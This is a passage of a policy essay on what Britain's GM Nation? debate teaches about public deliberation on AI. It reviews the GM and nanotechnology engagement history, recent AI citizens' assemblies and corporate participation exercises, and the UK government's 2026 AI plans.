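The scholar David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that people can still change a technology while it is new but do not know what it will do, and that by the time they know, changing it has become difficult and expensive. *Open Engagement*, an article on the biosciences, treats upstream engagement, or public discussion early in a technology's development, as part of the response to this dilemma. But people who discuss a technology before it exists must rely mostly on predictions from its supporters and opponents.

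Wilsdon and Willis think people should debate the predictions themselves, because research money follows them. They cite an American report that raised the prospect of "brain-to-brain interaction", and ask who decided that this was a goal worth paying for. Their argument is useful for deciding which research to fund, but does not help much with judging a particular crop. Nobody in 1980 could have known that GM beet would leave so many fewer weeds, yet that late discovery did more to stop the crop than any discussion of its purpose.

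Organised groups might also dominate an early debate. Tait (2010) argued in *The governance of science* that campaigners against GM crops had cast doubt on researchers' competence, brought about bans on trials and seriously affected the advice governments received. If they could do this with crops that scientists had studied for years, they might find it easier with a technology when there is no evidence to contradict them. Companies could also make promises that no evidence contradicts. Organisers can limit how many campaigners attend by recruiting the participants themselves, as the Steering Board did for its narrow-but-deep groups, but they cannot control what people read between meetings.

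A related worry is that early discussion hardens opinion before there is anything to decide, but the narrow-but-deep groups provide only weak evidence for this. Wilsdon and Willis accept that people form views through discussion rather than simply bringing them along, and see this as a reason to let public opinion and the technology influence each other as they develop.

Early engagement might also change nothing. Advocates of upstream engagement had a chance to test this with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules.

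### Nanotechnology as a test

In 2004 most uses of nanotechnology were still undecided, and policy-makers were desperate to stop it becoming "the next GM". The Royal Society spent a year on an inquiry into the technology's risks and social effects. The working group included an environmentalist, a consumer champion and Nick Pidgeon, who directed the evaluation of GM Nation?. The inquiry held workshops, published evidence on its website and called for public debate before opinion became polarised.

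Wilsdon and Willis admired the inquiry but thought its report still put risk first. The working group expected people to ask who would control nanotechnology and who would benefit, but did little about these questions beyond recommending more research. Wynne complains that one chapter repeats, nearly ten times, the assumption that early debate is for predicting impacts sooner.

The government's spending plans are stronger evidence, because they show who would make the choices. In its ten-year strategy, the government announced a board to help direct up to £178 million of public money for new technology. Its members would be mainly senior business leaders, with little or no room for the public. Wilsdon and Willis argued that if ministers were serious about upstream engagement, this board was one of the first places to start.

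Demos then organised the NanoDialogues, a series of government-funded public discussions. In a 2005 comment on Soft Machines, one of the organisers wrote that they had spent six months trying to persuade a company doing nanotechnology research to take part, so far without success. This was a serious gap, because British companies spent almost twice as much on research as the public sector. Engagement that reaches only universities and research councils misses most of the work. The GM crops in the British trials were also company products.

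Nanotechnology did not provoke a revolt as large as the one over GM food. The dialogues can't explain much of that, since most people knew little about the technology, let alone the dialogues.

### The advocates' second thoughts

By the time Wilsdon, Wynne and their colleague Jack Stilgoe wrote *The Public Value of Science* for Demos in 2005, much of the earlier confidence had gone. Jones remarked on the change in a post on Soft Machines. The Demos team feared that public engagement was "never quite impinging on fundamental practices, assumptions and cultures", he wrote, even though the news seemed good: upstream engagement was in fashion, and 86 per cent of people in a recent poll thought science made a good contribution to society. Part of the trouble was that universities' funding depended on papers in specialist journals, so scientists gained little from time spent with the public. In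 a press release copied in GMWatch's *Who's setting the agenda for science?* (2005), Wilsdon also warned that commercial pressure could stifle debate about the role of science.

Jones thought Demos had overlooked the market. In his example, young people might say nanotechnology should help the environment or end poverty, and then spend their money on iPods. Demos conceded the point in its reply, and the history of GM food also supports it.

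Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014), in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, called engagement a "necessary but insufficient" part of opening up science. They admitted that critics could accuse its advocates, who had included them, of "over-promising". They thought researchers had spent too much effort on grading individual exercises and too little on whether the institutions behind them changed. A research funder can run an excellent dialogue to win trust for a decision it has already made. They still supported engagement, but wanted scientists and funders to come under the same scrutiny as the public. They also recognised that it would be hard to prove engagement is worth the money, because its most useful results may embarrass the organisation that paid for it.

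The argument over GM crops has since returned with gene editing, a more precise way of altering genes. When the environment department consulted on its rules for gene editing, its chief scientific adviser called for a new public debate on GM. In *Talk with—not at—the public, or risk losing the argument again*, Stilgoe suspected that the adviser was mainly hoping for a different answer from the last one. *New genomic techniques, old divides*, a study of the people and organisations involved in Britain and the EU, found that both sides saw flaws in how governments had consulted them, and that the debate was still at an impasse "rooted in risk".

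## How does GM Nation? bear on public deliberation about AI?

People have warned since at least 2018 that AI could face a public backlash like the one against GM crops, but they rarely seem to mention GM Nation? itself. They usually mean the wider controversy, with its campaigns, hostile headlines and supermarkets that refused to sell GM food. Others want to involve the public early in decisions about AI, much as the critics of GM Nation? recommended, but do not mention GM.

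### What people have taken from the GM controversy

Several witnesses to the House of Lords committee on AI, including the Royal Academy of Engineering, feared that the public might turn against AI as it had against GM crops. In its 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, the committee thought GM companies had struggled to show shoppers what they would gain, and that people had therefore concluded that large corporations would take most of the benefit. It expected many of AI's benefits to be hard to see too, and warned of "GM-style opposition". It proposed that businesses pass on the benefits through new products and cheaper services.

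That remedy deals with only some of the concerns raised in 2003. People at GM Nation?'s first workshops also asked who controlled the technology and who made the decisions, and a cheaper service wouldn't settle either question. The Lords committee heard a similar objection. Some witnesses wanted public engagement to build trust in AI and so prevent a backlash, while others replied that some uses of AI would not deserve trust. The historian David Edgerton told the committee that the government should give people choices to make together, rather than try to make them "embrace changes that are dictated from above".

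Scientists have repeated the warning about a backlash. The physicist Jim Al-Khalili said in 2018 that AI might face one "potentially similar to the one we had with GM" (Laursen, 2018). Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, brought up GM crops when MPs asked her about AI before the first international AI summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. She hoped the summit would discuss public acceptance, the Indonesian news site VOI reported. An article in The Manila Times (2026) used the 1990s collapse of confidence in biotechnology to warn that distrust of AI could lead to tighter regulation. All these warnings present the backlash as the thing to avoid, a way of thinking that Wynne had objected to in the case of GM.

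In *Go Mobilize* (2023), Charlie Harrison studied the European protests against GM crops to see whether protests could bring about a pause in AI development. Harrison, who discloses having joined AI protests, counts the EU's halt to new GM crop approvals as a success for the protesters. The essay deals mostly with the late 1990s, before GM Nation? took place.

In *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, Stilgoe (2023) cited the 1975 Asilomar meeting, rather than GM Nation?, as a precedent for AI, although he had helped write one of the Demos pamphlets on public engagement. Scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree guidelines for the first genetic engineering, and they set the agenda themselves. Senator Ted Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. AI researchers held their own Asilomar meeting in 2017, and Stilgoe thought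 they repeated some of the same mistakes. "We now need some real democracy," he wrote, and he wanted the 2023 summit to hear from people whose livelihoods AI might disrupt.

Involve, a public participation charity, came closest to the practical lessons of GM Nation? in *How to stimulate effective public engagement on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2019). The report presents the results of three roundtables that Involve ran with the AI company DeepMind for academics, businesses and engagement specialists. Participants wanted companies to involve the public while developing an AI system instead of afterwards. They also wanted organisers to settle in advance who would act on the results and who would tell the public what had changed. This advice fits GM Nation? well because the government never explained how it would use the debate's findings, although Involve drew its examples from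 other fields, such as genome editing.

Involve also advised organisers to ask about particular uses, such as facial recognition or credit scores, because a discussion of "AI" in general soon loses focus. The Steering Board had instead let the public decide what the GM debate was about. Ministers can do more with an answer about facial recognition than with a general statement of unease, but people who discuss only facial recognition may never get to ask who owns the technology.

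### Exercises and proposals on AI

The 2023 summit concentrated on the safety of the most advanced AI. A series of events called the AI Fringe (2023) gave companies, academics and community groups a place to discuss everything else. Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have more say over data, organised a People's Panel on AI at the Fringe. Because the Fringe was separate from the summit, nobody at the summit had to respond to the panel. One of the panel's advisers, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told Connected by Data (2024) that surveys are good at capturing the attitudes of large numbers of people, while deliberation is better when people have to weigh trade-offs. The MORI survey showed that GM Nation? needed both surveys and deliberation.

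AI companies have sponsored their own public participation exercises, and some have hired staff to run them, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023). OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop pilot schemes. Moats and Ganguly criticised the programme in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024). In one exercise they describe, a participant writes about how to advise someone deciding whether to have an abortion. A chatbot then restates the value behind the answer and asks for a personal story to illustrate it. The eventual aim is to align an AI with values people agree on. Moats and Ganguly find it striking that developers are looking for methods that work on a large scale when specialists in public participation have used focus groups and consensus conferences for decades.

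Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. They voted on statements such as "AI should be interesting" and could add their own. According to Stilgoe's *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help*, Anthropic used the results to adjust its model Claude, and tests suggested that this reduced the model's biases. Stilgoe welcomes the attempt but thinks the AI companies are "interested in questions of design, not regulation". Participants could influence how Claude behaved but not whether Anthropic built a more powerful successor. Still, their answers changed a product, whereas GM Nation? did not clearly change the fate of any crop.

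Some governments have also asked the public about AI. Taiwan's digital ministry commissioned a research centre, CIDS, to run "Alignment Assemblies" on generative AI, which produces text and images. CIDS combined discussion sessions with data from Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements, according to Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance*. In the United States, Snohomish County, Washington, held a civic assembly in which 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how the county government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The organisers count more than 1,000 hours of work, about 25 per person, while members of GM Nation?'s narrow-but-deep groups met only twice.

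The table compares GM Nation? with the three AI exercises that had a definite sponsor and audience.

| Exercise | Sponsor | Who took part | Question | Who could act on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM Nation? | British government | Anyone who came forward, plus 77 recruited people | Whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially | Ministers, within EU law |
| Anthropic's exercise | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,000 Americans | What rules a chatbot should follow | Anthropic |
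| Alignment Assemblies | Taiwan's digital ministry | Professional groups and the public | What worries people about generative AI, and what they need | The ministry |
| Snohomish County assembly | The county, with two civic organisations | 40 randomly selected residents | How the county government should use AI | The county |

Snohomish County comes closest to solving the problems GM Nation? had. A lottery limited self-selection, and the county could carry out recommendations about its own offices without outside permission. But its question was modest, because a county can decide whether its staff use chatbots but has little influence over what AI companies build.

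National consultations on AI have often been open calls for comments, which share GM Nation?'s problem of self-selection. Colombia, for example, used an online form to ask citizens about a draft plan for adopting AI ethically. *Lost in Translation* (2025), subtitled "Policymakers are not really listening to Citizen Concerns about AI", compares the Colombian consultation with others in the United States and Australia. The British government at least gave Parliament a formal reply to GM Nation?, though several MPs complained that it was not really listening either.

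In 2026 campaigners asked for more ambitious exercises. The Citizens' Track on AI wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, and Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. In July the Citizens' Track published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on governing AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by the political theorist Landemore (2026), goes further and proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. That independence would protect the assembly from the suspicion that people felt towards ministers in 2003, but no government would have promised to listen to it. GM Nation? had little effect even though the British government had made that promise.

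Pull the Plug, a group that organised a march in London in early 2026, wants citizens' assemblies whose recommendations the government must carry out, according to Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026). No minister offered anything like that for GM Nation? in 2003.

### What the British government has promised

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Commons Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers on policy, that people should see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". He was answering the Labour MP Liam Byrne, who had asked about AI-enabled attacks and about companies that use AI to improve AI, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham then read out part of a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that AI was speeding up the development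 of new models and that nobody knew how far this would go.

Burnham's plans did not include a public debate. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and an attempt to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government announced no money for public deliberation and did not commit to responding to the results of any.

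In the plans for the compact, Burnham wants developers to tell governments and the public about the risks, and wants people to be confident that AI is "a force for good". These aims are reasonable, but they involve informing and reassuring people without asking what they think AI is for. He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to OpenAI's. He also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, which is a respectable alternative to a public debate because voters can remove a government, while nobody elects the members of a citizens' assembly. But his announcement contained no equivalent of Beckett's promise in 2002 to hold a debate and listen to it.

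The government can hold a public dialogue on AI through Sciencewise, a programme set up in 2004 and funded by the science department, which supports public dialogues on science and technology and can pay up to half the cost. Each dialogue must have a clear link to a policy decision and establish who will be listening, according to the programme's director, Weeks (2026), in *Sciencewise*. Both requirements would have helped GM Nation? in 2003.

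Weeks's main example is a 2012 dialogue on an IVF technique that uses genetic material from three people to prevent mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator heard from more than 1,000 members of the public and almost 2,000 other interested people and groups. Parliament approved the technique in 2015 with little controversy, and in 2025 newspapers reported the births of eight healthy babies. Weeks credits the dialogue for this, because it brought out people's moral concerns in time for the rules to address them. Weeks may be right, but Weeks runs the programme, and the technique also offered families an obvious benefit. The decision also concerned a single medical treatment, and few questions about AI are that narrow.

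### Where the comparison holds

The best argument for learning from GM Nation? is that people ask much the same things about AI as they asked about GM crops. In a Royal Society study, quoted in *AI in the UK*, participants judged machine learning, a common method of building AI, by its users' intentions and by who would benefit. They also asked whether another approach would do the job. In the study's 2017 survey, 89 per cent of people had heard of at least one use of machine learning, but only 9 per cent knew the term. People could ask sensible questions about machine learning without knowing the term, just as people at the GM workshops had done without knowing much about genetics.

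Opinion about AI is also mixed. The Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed existing research and found that people liked some uses of AI, such as those in health, and had concerns about others. In a survey of British attitudes to science, Ipsos found that AI had joined GM crops and animal research among the subjects that polarise opinion. If the government put a feedback form about AI online, people with the strongest views would probably be the most likely to fill it in. An open debate would also be harder to protect than in 2003. The Steering Board's check for copied text would no longer be much use, because a campaign or company can now use AI to write thousands of differently worded answers. This is a good reason to choose participants by lottery and confirm who they are.

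Opinion could also change quickly. Harrison reports that opposition to GM food in Britain rose from 33 to 51 per cent between 1996 and 1999, and attributes the rise partly to events unrelated to GM crops, such as BSE and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Similar shocks may change opinion about AI. Burnham said that a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI tools, and ordered an urgent investigation. If the government waits for a scandal before it consults people, it may find them as suspicious as they were in 2003.

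Campaigners and companies would both try to influence a debate on AI, as they did with GM crops, but the balance of power between them might differ. Opponents of GM crops had allies among farmers, consumer groups and religious groups, as well as Green parties in several European governments. Harrison found in 2023 that AI protesters had few political allies, and the London march in 2026 drew about 500 people. The companies are also far richer. Harrison put the value of the large technology firms behind advanced AI at almost $5 trillion in 2023, compared with about $47 billion, in 2023 dollars, for the GM seed company Monsanto in the late 1990s. Harrison doubted that AI firms were yet spending more on lobbying than the biotech industry did in the 1990s, but thought this might change.

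### Where it breaks down

The best argument against the comparison is that GM Nation? had a decision to inform. Ministers had to say whether Britain would support growing particular crops, and everyone knew a decision was coming. By contrast, many companies, most of them abroad, make decisions about AI, as do the employers and public bodies that buy their products. Britain no longer has to follow EU law, so in one sense it has more freedom to regulate AI than Beckett had with GM maize. But a law is hard to enforce on a service that people can reach from anywhere, and easier to get round than a ban on growing GM maize would have been. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that hides a user's location rose by 400 per cent, according to Harrison.

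GM crops were also at an earlier stage in 2003 than AI is now. Ministers could still refuse them without taking anything away from British farmers, whereas more than a billion people already use AI. A debate on whether to have chatbots at all would therefore come much later in the technology's adoption than GM Nation? did. But a debate on whether companies should let AI build its own successors could still be held before that happens, and this is the kind of question that Wilsdon and Willis wanted the public to discuss. Participants would have to rely on predictions, many of them from the companies themselves.

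Shoppers and supermarkets did more than the debate to keep GM food out of Britain, and it is hard to see who could do the same with AI. Harrison argues that a boycott is unlikely to stop AI because the leading firms were not building their models for short-term profit, AI has too many uses, and many of the models are free. The first reason rests on figures from 2023, but the other two still seem right. The Lords committee pointed out that people often do not know that they are dealing with AI. They also can't easily refuse a system that their employer or council has chosen, and they may not want to, because many of them find AI useful. Employees may have more power than customers. In 2018, after 3,000 Google staff signed a letter against the company's work on a military drone project, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

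The speed of AI development makes public deliberation harder. Two and a half years passed between the AEBC's proposal for a GM debate and the government's decision. Because the industry had agreed to wait, the crops people discussed in 2003 were the ones ministers ruled on in 2004. AI companies have no such agreement, and they might replace a model several times while participants spent two years considering its risks. Participants' views on who should control AI would stay relevant for longer than their views on any model. Even so, Making Science Public (2025), a blog on science and society, lists the speed of development and the power of private companies among the reasons older methods of engagement need rethinking for AI.

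One response would be to keep a panel going and bring it new questions as they arise. Involve complained in 2019 that engagement on AI consisted of one-off exercises that did not build on each other. Morley's objection to a rolling debate was fair for a few crop varieties that were not changing, but it would be weaker for AI, especially for decisions that ministers do control, such as how hospitals, schools and the police use it.
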